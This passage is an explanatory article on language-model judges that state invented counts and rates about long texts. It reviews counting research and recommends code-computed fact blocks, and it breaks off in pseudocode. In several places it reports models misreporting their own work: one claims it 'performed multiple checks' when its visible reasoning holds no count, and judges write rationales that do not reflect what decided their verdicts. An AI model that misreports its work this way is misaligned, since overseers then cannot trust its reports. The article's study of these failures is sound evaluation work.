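# Giving a language-model judge computed facts so that it does not invent statistics about long texts

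## What a judge does with a long text, and how it comes to invent statistics

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human reader. Developers use judges to grade chatbot replies, summaries, essays and agent logs (step-by-step records of an AI system working towards a goal), mostly because expert readers are slow and expensive. The practice has spread fast. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 7 studies with such a judge in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

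A judge that gives a tutoring session three points out of five will also write a paragraph of reasons if the prompt asks for one. When the session is long, those reasons may include statistical claims, such as how many questions the tutor asked, what share of the student's answers were right, or whether the messages grew shorter. Unless someone has measured the text, the judge generates these claims the same way it generates the rest of its prose, even though they look like measurements.

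### What goes in and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes a judge by its inputs and outputs. The inputs are the text to judge, the criteria to judge it by and sometimes a reference, such as a model answer. The possible outputs are a verdict (a score, a label or a preference), an explanation of the verdict and suggestions for improvement.

Some judges score one text at a time, while others see two and pick the better one. Explaining the score of a single tutoring session invites an absolute claim ("asks a question in most replies"). Explaining a comparison invites a relative one ("tutor A asks more questions than tutor B"), which can be true even if the judge has both counts wrong. Comparison also has problems. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of replies and found that ten favoured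 the longer reply more often than human annotators did.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. A false number in the rationale can therefore influence the verdict if the prompt asks for the rationale first. If the verdict comes first, the number can only make the verdict look better supported.

The model also reads in tokens, and its context length is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Current limits are high. *DeReAct*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, used Claude Opus 4.7, which has a context length of one million tokens, to read complete agent logs. For one set of logs, the judge had to answer three true-or-false questions, none of which required it to give a rate: whether the final answer followed from information in the log, whether the agent had kept to the required sources,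 and whether it had admitted to guessing.

### Why long texts invite claims about frequency and change

A judge of a short reply can quote the sentence that is wrong. The criteria for a long conversation tend to concern habits (whether the tutor draws out the student's own thinking) or development (whether the tutor steps back as the student improves), and no single passage is enough to assess either. To support a verdict on a habit, the judge has to generalise over the whole text, and the most convincing way to do that is to give a percentage.

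Consider an invented example. A tutoring conversation contains 150 messages from the tutor, and a judge has to score how well the tutor uses questions. The judge writes that the tutor asks a question in "about 80%" of replies throughout. These are the true figures:

| Tutor messages | Messages with a question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 41 | 82% |
| 51–100 | 33 | 66% |
| 101–150 | 19 | 38% |
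| All 150 | 93 | 62% |

Both claims in the judge's sentence are false. A rate of 80% would mean that 120 messages contain a question, but only 93 do. "Throughout" implies that the rate held steady, but it fell by more than half. The second error is probably worse for anyone who wants to help the tutor, because the decline is the most useful fact about this conversation.

The judge makes this mistake even with the whole conversation in its context. Suppose the tutor's messages average 60 words and the student's 150 replies average 20. The conversation is then 12,000 words long, or about 16,000 tokens by the usual rule of thumb for English, and a one-million-token context could hold about sixty conversations of that length. But the conversation contains 150 small facts (question or no question) and no sentence that gives their total, so the judge has to add them up itself. Combining many scattered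 observations into one total, rate or trend is called aggregation.

In the tutoring case, all the evidence is in the text, but it has not been combined. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a different difficulty, in which the evidence lies outside the supplied text. For example, a judge cannot tell whether a code patch runs by reading it.

The judge may have arrived at "about 80%" in one of three ways. The figure fits the first fifty messages almost exactly, so the judge may have extended an early impression to the rest. It may have tried to count and lost track, since models are unreliable at counting over long inputs. Or it may not have counted at all and written a likely figure for a tutor who asks many questions. The sentence would read the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the number is right.

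### What makes a statistic fabricated

A fabricated statistic is a count, rate or trend that a judge states in its rationale but that the judged text does not support. "Fabricated" does not imply intent to deceive. The claim doesn't have to include a number. "The tutor asks more and more questions" states a trend, which is false in the example. Some tolerance is reasonable, so "about 80%" would be fair for a true rate of 78%. Checking a claim also requires defining its terms, because the number of questions depends on whether "Try the next step?" counts as one.

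Three other faults can appear in the same rationale and need different remedies. One is an invented quotation, as when the judge quotes the tutor as writing "just copy my answer" and the tutor never wrote it. A text search exposes this without any counting.

A judge can also draw a bad conclusion from a correct number, and more accurate counting would not prevent this. For example, it might accurately report that questions fell to 38% in the last third and infer that the tutor had lost interest, when the student had mastered the method by then and was working through exercises alone.

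Finally, the judge might give a poor session five out of five because the tutor was "warm and patient". This verdict is wrong, but it contains no statistic to correct.

Writers on judges use "ground truth" in two senses, and these distinctions depend on both. One is a fact that somebody can measure from the text, for example that 93 of the 150 messages contain a question. The other is a reference label, the verdict that the judge ought to reach, which usually comes from people. If three experienced teachers give the session two points out of five, that score is the reference label. The judge's agreement is how closely its scores match such labels.

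Anyone who applies the same definition of a question to the same messages will get 93 again, but teachers may disagree about the score, all with good reasons. Li, Li and colleagues cite a case from their healthcare review in which the choice of label alone changed a judge's result. The judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A judge can therefore be right by one standard and wrong by the other, for example if it gives the session the teachers' two points but still writes "about 80%".

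### What researchers have documented

The clearest record of false counts comes from language models asked to measure texts rather than judge them. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared several models' figures for the same texts, including a ratio that depends on the total number of words. The totals that the models reported, or that their ratios implied, ranged from about a tenth of the true word count to more than twice it. One model, DeepSeek, wrote in its answers that it estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. Different rules for what counts as a word might explain a small gap, but hardly one this large. The result shows that a model asked for a measurement may return a rough guess instead, but it does not show how often false counts appear in judges' rationales.

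Other studies document invented faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk in which a program inserts one faulty step into a correct run, so that the right label for each of the 400 runs is certain. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, was given only the request and the final reply, and flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. Its input was identical to its input for the clean runs, so it could not have detected the faults and would have flagged the clean runs just as often. When instructed to check each step, the same model caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. The false alarms in this study were verdicts rather than statistics, and the remedy was to direct the judge to the evidence.

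In the healthcare review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues warn of "evaluation hallucination", in which judges may misdescribe the replies they assess, fabricate flaws or alter the task. The studies they cite are narrower than the warning. Curran, Neehal and colleagues (2024) examined a prototype judge built on GPT-4o in a benchmark for clinical trial design, and found that it "solved" matching tasks by changing the problems it had to match. In *CTBench*, for example, a benchmark of this type, the evaluator compares the patient characteristics that a model proposed for a trial with those the trial recorded. The other study, by Vasilev and colleagues, found that judges were unreliable at detecting invented facts in clinical summaries, which is different from inventing facts themselves. As the review describes them, neither study measured how often judges state false numbers.

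### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Most tests of judges would miss a fabricated statistic because they compare verdicts with reference labels and don't check the rationale. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models can match human decisions while relying on incorrect rationales. Even the strongest models tested reached less than 40% consistency with the reasons people gave.

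In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more narrowly by planting a known error in one of two answers and checking whether judges that chose the right answer also named the relevant error or point of comparison. On 245 difficult items, seven judges gave such a rationale for between 44% and 92% of their correct verdicts, though the samples behind these shares were small and the intervals wide. Even with that uncertainty, the results show that a judge can have a high share and still seldom be correct. GPT-4o-mini gave a sound rationale for 75% of its correct verdicts, but its verdict and rationale were both right on only about 20% of items.

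Conversely, Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges in *PRIMEAPE* could write rationales that fully supported their own verdicts when those verdicts disagreed with human preferences. Agreement between a rationale and a verdict is therefore weak evidence that either is correct. In the tutoring example, "about 80% throughout" is quite consistent with a high score.

Training may do little to stop a judge from inventing statistics. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that a judge trained only on whether its verdicts are correct gets the same signal for a correct verdict whether the reasoning behind it is sound or flawed. Such training does not penalize a made-up percentage when the verdict is correct.

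A judge's rationale may not report what produced its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects exactly those features of the texts that determined the judge's ranking. A persuasive explanation that cites features that did not affect the decision is a rationalisation.

Until recently, few people had checked whether the reasons a judge gives are faithful. Chehbouni and colleagues reported in a 2025 review that several studies had found closer correlation with human scores when judges wrote out their reasons, but none of those studies had tested this. Some had measured whether the explanations were coherent or stable, and others had not evaluated them at all. The gain in agreement now looks uncertain too, since the *PRIMEAPE* tests found no consistent improvement from asking for rationales.

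Faithfulness and accuracy are separate properties of a rationale, and a fabricated statistic is a failure of accuracy. The judge in the example may have based its score on the belief that the tutor asks questions 80% of the time, in which case its rationale is faithful but false. Given the correct figures, the judge might quote "62%, falling from 82% to 38%" but base its score on the tutor's friendly tone, which would make the rationale accurate but unfaithful. Code can check the quoted figures against the conversation, but it can't determine from the conversation alone what the score was based on.

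### Four ways to handle the numbers

The simplest approach is to ask the judge to go through the text and keep a tally before it gives a verdict. Another approach, injection, uses ordinary code to measure the text under fixed definitions, then puts the results in the judge's prompt as a fact block. A developer can instead give the judge a code tool, which lets it write and run its own code while judging. If code can directly measure what is being judged, the score may not need a model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) computes from transcripts how much of the required material an agent covered, and uses a judge only for the runs with incomplete coverage.

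## Letting the model count for itself

Asking the judge to count for itself takes only one more line in the prompt, such as "count the tutor's questions before you give a score", and there are good arguments for doing so.

### The case for direct reading

Much of what people want to know about a long conversation is hard to define in code. A program can find question marks, but it can't easily tell condescension from encouragement, or a hint from an answer. "Have you checked the sign in line two?" could be a hint or an answer, depending on what the student had just written. A language model can often make these distinctions because it reads the message in context.

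Code also measures only what somebody thought to measure. Suppose the tutor starts answering its own questions halfway through the session. The share of messages with a question would stay the same, but a judge reading the whole session might notice the change without being told to look for it.

Conversations are also hard to cut into countable pieces. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds part of its benchmark from transcripts of a broadcast Dungeons & Dragons game. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later, or decide afterwards that an event went differently. A program that counted mentions would count that spell several times.

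Finally, models are improving. On the more artificial part of the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25 out of 100 on inputs of 128,000 tokens, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62. A developer who writes code to measure texts today may be working around a weakness that will soon disappear.

Most of these arguments are about recognising things in a text. They are strong reasons to have a model read the text, but they don't show that the model can count what it has recognised. Researchers have mostly tested counting by asking models for only a total. These tests measure a skill that judges need, but not how often a judge's rationale contains a false count.

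### How far models can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave each model a row of identical letters separated by commas, asked how many there were, and accepted only the exact number. They tested lengths in ascending order from one and allowed no tools. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not.

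The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of this, because models slip now and then on short rows and recover. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some length beyond its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore fit two accuracy rates to the whole record, one above a half for lengths up to a cut and one below a half for lengths beyond it. If a cut leaves $m_1$ lengths before it and $m_2$ after it, and the model answered $a_1$ and $a_2$ of these exactly, the log-likelihood of the cut is

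$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \left[ a_i \ln \frac{a_i}{m_i} + (m_i - a_i) \ln \left( 1 - \frac{a_i}{m_i} \right) \right].$$

The capacity is the cut with the highest value. Dai and Fan accept it only if two rates improve on a single rate by more than the logarithm of the number of lengths tried.

Suppose a model answers exactly at 48 of the first 50 lengths and at 2 of the next 20. A cut after 50 gives rates of 96% and 10%, with a log-likelihood of about −14.9. A single rate of 71% for the whole record gives about −41.9. The gain of 27 is far more than $\ln 70$ (about 4.2), so if no other cut fits better, the capacity is 50.

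Dai and Fan measured 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning (text that a model writes for itself before it answers). In every measurement that established a limit, the model lost count far below the ceiling of 3,000 letters. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Among models from 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Grok 4.6 reached 226.

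The hope that newer models will count better gets only weak support. The median capacity was 35 for the four models from 2023 and 56 for those from 2026, while the median context length grew about eighty times. In some product lines, capacity fell:

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
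| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so the small differences here mean little, but that variation is much too small to explain the drop after Opus 4.6.

Reasoning did not help the typical model. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan could run with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. An output limit cut off sixteen of the reasoning runs, but quadrupling the limit moved the median change only from zero to one letter.

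Accuracy drops abruptly. Claude Fable 5 gave the exact number at least 80% of the time at 313 letters, but at most 20% of the time at 345. A developer who checks a judge's counts on short transcripts could therefore find no errors and still get wrong totals on slightly longer ones.

Gemini 3.7 Flash's answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit, so it might give 197 for a row of 297 letters. Other wrong answers clustered around round numbers, whatever the true length. A reader might mistake 197 for a careful count because it isn't round, but it is as far off as a rough guess would be.

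### Why a transcript differs from a row of letters

Claude Fable 5's capacity of 317 is for counting identical letters, which is an unusual task. Counting questions in a transcript is easier in one way and harder in others, so the model might fail on a transcript with 300 messages or succeed on one with 400.

Messages in a transcript are easier to count than identical letters because they differ from one another. In a row of identical letters, the model can't tell from a note such as "40 so far" where to continue. In a transcript, the judge can write "message 40, about fractions: 31 questions so far" and continue from that message. Dai and Fan tested three models on tasks with distinct steps. One task gave a starting number followed by a list of additions and subtractions. Claude Sonnet 5, whose capacity for identical letters was about 90, kept the running total with almost no errors up to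 320 steps, the most they tried.

Transcripts are harder because the judge has to decide which messages to count. Dai and Fan also mixed a target item with other items and asked six open-weight models (models anyone can download) to say immediately how many target items there were. The models gave the exact number only 10% to 48% of the time, though they were reliable at the same counts when all the items were identical.

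A judge also has other work to do, such as tracking a second habit or deciding on the score. There is only limited evidence that this hurts its counting. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity fell by a third when it also had to follow a chain of references, but most of the other extra tasks made little difference.

Even small changes in presentation can affect how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Models mostly kept their ranking when the symbols changed, so counting capacity is more useful for choosing between judges than for predicting the length at which a particular judge will miscount.

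### Totals over long lists and conversations

OOLONG is closer to a judge's work. In its synthetic part, the model reads a long list of short texts, such as phone messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The prompt names the possible categories, for example spam and not spam, but doesn't give each text's category. The questions ask how many texts belong to a category, what one user's texts have in common, or how the mix of categories changed after a certain date. To answer, the model has to classify the texts, pick out the relevant ones and combine them, much as a judge must to support a claim about a tutor's habits.

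The realistic part uses the game transcripts. An episode averages about 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs combine 24 episodes. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, such as how many rolls the players made in an episode. Bertsch and colleagues scored the answers against statistics that fans of the programme had already compiled by hand.

When the answer is a label, a date or a user, the model must match it exactly. For a number, the score is

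$$0.75^{|\text{error}|}.$$

In the tutoring example, where the true number is 93, an answer of 92 would score 0.75 and an answer of 90 would score 0.42. The judge's "about 80%", or 120 messages, would score about 0.0004. The rule ignores the size of the total, so an error of three lowers the score by the same amount when the true number is 5 as when it is 93. But 90 messages out of 150 is 60%, and few readers would object to that in place of 62%. OOLONG's scoring is therefore stricter than necessary for claims about shares in a rationale.

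These are the scores out of 100 for five models at different input lengths, in tokens:

| Model | Synthetic, 16K | Synthetic, 64K | Synthetic, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.6 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.8 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
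| GPT-5.2 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

The tutoring conversation is about 16,000 tokens long. At that length the two best models do well but still lose 12 to 16 points on questions whose individual parts are easy. At 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 3 Pro scores above 50 on the synthetic part. All five models tested now have newer successors, so the scores may understate what current judges can do.

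The models lost some points because they returned no answer. With synthetic inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing for 64% of questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same for 45%. DeepSeek R1 had this problem at every length and scored below random guessing on the synthetic part. In a sample of 2,400 of its reasoning texts, 56% contained no answer.

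GPT-5.2 often refused instead. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the synthetic questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. GPT-5 scores higher on OOLONG as a result. GPT-5.2's behavior might well be preferable in a judge, because a false count in a rationale is worse than an admission that there is no reliable count. However, a judge is useless if it runs out of tokens before giving a verdict.

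### Adding up is the bottleneck

A wrong total could come from misreading individual texts or from failing to combine them. To tell these apart, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the synthetic questions again with the correct category next to every text, so the models only had to find the relevant texts and add them up. Scores rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points, and the gain did not consistently grow with input length, so most of the errors came from these two steps.

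Bertsch and colleagues deliberately made the categories in this test easy by choosing simple classification tasks and removing every text that two weaker models both misclassified. A judge looking for condescension would make more labelling errors than one looking for spam, and correct labels would probably help it more.

Even so, this result matters most to the case for direct reading. Deciding whether a message is condescending may well require a language model, but code can add up the decisions without error. The result also suggests that a fact block should contain totals. If it only marked which messages are questions, the judge would still have to count them, which is the part models do worst.

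Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, found a similar weakness with business documents. Roig's benchmark, RIKER, fills a database with invented facts and then generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so the database holds the right answer to every question. Some questions need only one document, such as what the rent is in a particular lease, while others need several, such as how many leases one landlord holds.

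On short inputs, some models did equally well on questions about a single document and questions that combine documents. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91% of the single-document questions and 93% of the combined questions correctly, but at 200,000 tokens it answered 89% and 60%. At 128,000 tokens, all 24 models that Roig tested did worse on the combined questions. A judge that quotes a long log accurately may therefore still get its totals wrong. Roig cautions that errors on the combined questions can have several causes, including missed documents, faulty arithmetic and limits on what the model can keep track of.

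A model that searches a long transcript for relevant passages can do worse than one that reads the whole transcript. Bertsch and colleagues tested this on the game transcripts, using an agent built on GPT-5 that could search by keyword and run code in up to five steps. The agent scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the transcript directly when there was one episode, and 18 points lower when there were two. This is good evidence for reading a conversation in full, since an event may pass without any predictable keyword, but it is weaker evidence about judges with code tools in general, because the test covered one simple agent with few steps.

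### Missed items, wrong labels and wrong sums

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, looked more closely at how models get totals wrong. They gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 items at once and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of texts with a positive tone. They used only items that all the models had answered correctly one at a time, so the difficulty of individual items can't explain the failures.

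On average, the models lost a little accuracy between about 20 and 100 items and much more above 200. At 2,000 items, every model gave the exact answer less than 20% of the time. Across all sizes, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60%.

Chen and colleagues then had twelve models, chosen partly for their low cost, write down an answer for each item before giving the total. The written answers show where a mistake entered. In the tutoring example, a judge might skip messages 60 to 70, mislabel "Try the next step?", or label all 150 messages correctly and still report 97 questions instead of 93. The twelve models made all three kinds of mistake. Above 100 items, roughly 25% to 45% of failures involved both wrong labels and a wrong sum.

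Models therefore mislabel items in bulk that they label correctly one at a time. When Grok 4 Fast made any mistakes, it mislabeled 117 items on average, compared with about 10 for GPT-5 Nano. An inexact total from GPT-5 Nano might still be close enough for a rationale, but an error of 117 labels could reverse a conclusion.

The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to each item, raising the average length from 136 to 326 tokens, and success rates hardly changed. Among inputs with the same number of items, they found no significant relation between length and success. A judge may therefore count more accurately in a session of 150 long messages than in one of 600 short messages with the same number of words. The number of items may also explain part of Roig's result, because the longer inputs in RIKER contained more documents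 (637 at 200,000 tokens, against 110 at 32,000).

A developer could use this by having the judge read 50 messages at a time. Counts from three blocks of 50 would also show the decline in the tutor's questions, which a single total would hide. The three counts still need to be combined, but that is much easier than combining 150 numbers.

Models seldom warn that a count may be unreliable. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the model gave answers for the first items and omitted the rest, nearly always when there were 500 items or more. It suggested working in batches in only 27 of those runs. A judge that stops marking messages partway through a log may report a total as if it had covered the whole log.

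Errors can appear with very short inputs too. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven older open-weight models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Qwen 2.5 32B always counted ten common words correctly but was right about eleven only 5% of the time, because it tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. OLMo 2 32B tended to give one of a few middling numbers. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it nearly always counted too few. No single correction would fix all of these models. Averaging several answers from the same judge would not remove such an error either, because the answers would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

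Ait Hou and colleagues could recover the true count from each model's internal activity in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced a similar failure in three small models to a late processing step that replaces the correct count with a fixed wrong answer. Two larger models in the same study counted ten repetitions of "apple" correctly, but gave wrong answers when one "banana" replaced the fifth word. These models are small or old, and a current judge is unlikely to fail on ten words. But the studies show that a model can take in every item and still state the wrong number, so a longer context would not necessarily prevent false counts.

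### Where written reasoning helps

Reasoning made no difference to the median count of identical letters, but it helps much more when the items are distinct. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. They compared reasoning with immediate answers in twelve groups of open-weight models.

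Even in the shortest passages, the median accuracy of immediate answers fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy across all lengths and counts by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

Shan and colleagues examined two of the models internally and found a likely reason. When a model answers at once, it attends to many records together and forms an imprecise estimate of their number. If it reasons first, it can write out the records one by one, and each step directs its attention to the next record. This method depends on telling the records apart, which explains why it does little for identical letters. Messages in a transcript are much closer to the records than to the letters.

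Written steps have a weakness of their own, because every step can fail. If a model misses each of $N$ records independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance that it finds them all is

$$(1-\gamma)^N.$$

With a miss rate of 1%, a judge would correctly handle all 150 tutor messages only about 22% of the time. But it would make only one or two mistakes on average, which would change the share of questions by about one percentage point. Small, scattered misses are therefore a minor problem for a rate, but they matter more if the verdict depends on an exact number, such as whether an agent broke a rule twice or three times.

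The miss rate also rises with length. With five records, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B was right 97% of the time in passages of 1,000 tokens and 70% in passages of 20,000. Reasoning for longer doesn't reliably make up for this. In OOLONG's synthetic part, a higher reasoning setting helped the small model GPT-5 Nano on shorter inputs, but the advantage practically disappeared beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues found that, at the same input length, Gemini 3 Pro made more errors when it reasoned for longer, perhaps because harder questions cause both.

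Models count worst when they have to give a score immediately, so a developer who wants the judge to count should have it number the messages and mark each one before it gives the total. For a conversation with a few dozen relevant messages, a written tally by a strong model may well be good enough, and anyone can check the marks against the text.

Without such marks, a judge's statement that it counted carefully is poor evidence that it did. Dai and Fan read the reasoning behind 697 wrong answers and found that in 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible work. Some models gave a number first and then wrote checks that agreed with it. One model, given 37 letters, answered 36 and wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but its visible reasoning contained no counting. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so a model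 may have done work that Dai and Fan could not see. Correct answers could have equally little support. Another model abandoned its tally at 93 letters and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct.

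## Measuring first and putting the results in the prompt

Injection leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code, which does it better than a language model. The judge still reads the conversation and decides the score, but no longer has to produce the statistics.

### What injection offers

Suppose a tutoring company scores every session, and a tutor disputes a two out of five. According to the rationale, the share of messages with a question fell from 82% to 38%. The tutor can ask what counts as a question, run the program that produced those figures on the same transcript, and get the same figures. The tutor may still object to the definition or the score, but will know where the numbers came from.

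Putting measurements in the prompt also gives every judge the same figures. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) had models rate the length of one fixed paragraph, and five of them gave word counts ranging from 79 to 120. Claude Opus 4.5 counted about 120 words, judged the paragraph comparable in length to a reference text and rated it 6 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 79, judged it noticeably shorter than the reference and rated it 4. One line of code would have given the correct count, and the judges could then have disagreed only about whether that length was impressive.

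Measuring takes little computation. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that turns raw agent logs into structured records and running totals. The program parsed 104 megabytes of logs in 0.4 seconds on one processor core. A fact block of a few hundred tokens also adds little computation for a judge that already reads a 16,000-token conversation.

All this concerns the quality of the figures. A judge given correct figures will probably invent fewer of its own, but nobody appears to have compared the number of fabricated statistics in judges' rationales with and without a fact block.

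### Choosing what to measure

The developer can start from the rubric and ask, for each criterion, which counts, rates or trends a judge could cite as evidence. If the criterion is whether the tutor draws out the student's thinking, useful features include the share of tutor messages that contain a question and the number of words the tutor and the student each write. If the criterion is whether the tutor gives less help as the student improves, the same features are useful when computed separately for each part of the session. Some criteria, such as warmth, may have no features worth measuring.

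Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, gave the judge up to ten features, such as the number of words and the number of nouns, that earlier research had found to correlate at 0.6 or higher with essay scores. They kept the list short because long prompts can make models perform worse. The weakness of this method is that a feature can correlate with scores without being a reason for a good score. For example, few rubrics reward an essay for the number of nouns it contains.

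Developers can test whether a measurement is useful by removing it. In *Automated evaluation of children's speech fluency for low-resource languages*, Zhang, Abdul Latiff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini measurements of children's speech and asked it to score the children's fluency. For Malay, the scores correlated with human scores at 0.92. Without the word error rate, which compares the speech recogniser's transcript with the correct words, the correlation fell to 0.85. Removing any other single measurement lowered it by at most 0.03.

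Some features need more than code:

| Feature of the tutoring session | Who or what supplies it | How to treat it in the fact block |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and words per speaker | Code | Exact |
| Tutor messages with a question mark | Code | Exact |
| Time between messages | Code, if the log has timestamps | Exact |
| Words from a list of praise words | Code | Exact for the list, but a weak guide to tone |
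| Student messages that refer back to earlier ones | A classifier or second model | Label as an estimate |
| Tutor messages that give a hint | A classifier or second model | Label as an estimate |
| Whether a hint came at the right moment | The judge | Leave out |
| Whether the student really understood | The judge, with quotations | Leave out |

Researchers already separate exact features from estimates. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used code to compute features such as word count, paragraph count and the ratio of unique words. It used a separate model to compare pairs of texts on task-specific qualities, and that model was not told which model had written the texts or under what conditions.

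A single score can also combine computed counts with a model's labels. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) defines an engagement score for conversations between students and AI systems. Code counts the exchanges, which make up 40% of the score. A language model identifies follow-up questions, references to earlier messages and acknowledgements, which make up the other 60%. A fact block that listed only the final score would not show how much of it depends on the model's labels.

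Estimates can be wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose a classifier finds a share $s$ of the real hints and wrongly labels a share $f$ of all other messages as hints. If the true share of hints is $p$, the measured share will on average be

$$sp + f(1-p).$$

A classifier that flags 90% of the messages it should ($s = 0.9$) and 10% of those it should not ($f = 0.1$) reports a share of 26% when the true share is 20%. If its error rates stay the same throughout the session, it also understates trends, because the measured change is only $s - f$, or 80%, of the true change. The developer can estimate both error rates from a few hundred hand-labelled messages, correct the figure and put the error rates next to it in the fact block.

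An exact count can also depend on a model's estimate. In *TermJudge* (2026), a method for judging technical terms in translated documents, GPT-4.1-mini finds the French words that translate each English term, and code then compares and groups them. The groups can therefore contain the model's mistakes.

How much such mistakes matter depends on the model that makes them. Zhang and colleagues used a speech recogniser that had an error rate of about 14% for Malay and 40% for Tamil when children described pictures. Their fluency scores correlated with human scores at 0.92 for Malay but only 0.66 for Tamil, a gap they attribute to the recogniser.

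### Fixing the definitions

Two features with similar names can behave very differently. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, measured English learners' speaking speed in two ways. Words per second of total time correlated at 0.68 with human fluency ratings, but the correlation was only 0.08 when Uehara excluded pauses, defined as silences of at least 250 milliseconds.

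The fact block in the example prompt that Hou and colleagues published has a wrong label and an undefined term. It lists "total number of characters" twice, once as 1,229 and once as 279, which is the essay's word count. It also gives the number of "unique words", which Hou and colleagues define as words that occur only once. The prompt omits this definition, so a model could easily take the phrase to mean the number of different words.

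These are easy mistakes to make, and readers can find them only because Hou and colleagues printed the whole prompt. Simple automatic checks would have caught the first one, because a text can't have fewer characters than words and two rows shouldn't have the same name.

### Parsing the text and testing the code

The program first has to split the transcript into messages and assign each one to a speaker. This is simple if the log labels the speakers, and much harder with recordings. Uehara's clips contained both a learner and an interviewer, so any timing feature could have mixed the two. Software that separates speakers by voice was unreliable because the voices were too similar by its measure. Uehara relied mainly on official transcripts of the learner's words, then checked the features against a second method of separating the speakers. The two methods ranked the learners similarly, with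 correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 depending on the feature.

A correct formula can give a wrong answer because of how a log records data. In the agent logs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp parsed, one message could span several records, each repeating the token count for the whole message. Adding up the records would have overstated the tokens by up to 3.49 times, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp counted each message once. They also wrote a separate program to recompute the totals of other facts from the raw logs of five long runs, and found no mismatches.

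For the tutoring example, a person should count the questions in a random sample of messages by hand and compare the counts with the program's. If the counts match for every message in a sample of 100, the program's error rate is probably below 3%, since a program with a 3% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time. Deliberately adding difficult cases also helps, such as a tutor quoting the question from an exercise, a web address with a question mark, or "tell me why" without a question mark.

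### A fact block for the tutoring session

The code for the tutoring session can be short:

```
turns   = parse(transcript)      # speaker and text, in order
tutor   = texts where speaker is "tutor"
student = texts where speaker is "student"
stop with an error if len(tutor) + len(student) != len(turns)

for each third of the session, then for the whole session:
    Q = number of tutor messages with "?" outside quotation marks
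    R = Q / number of tutor messages
    T = mean words per tutor message
    S = mean words per student message
```

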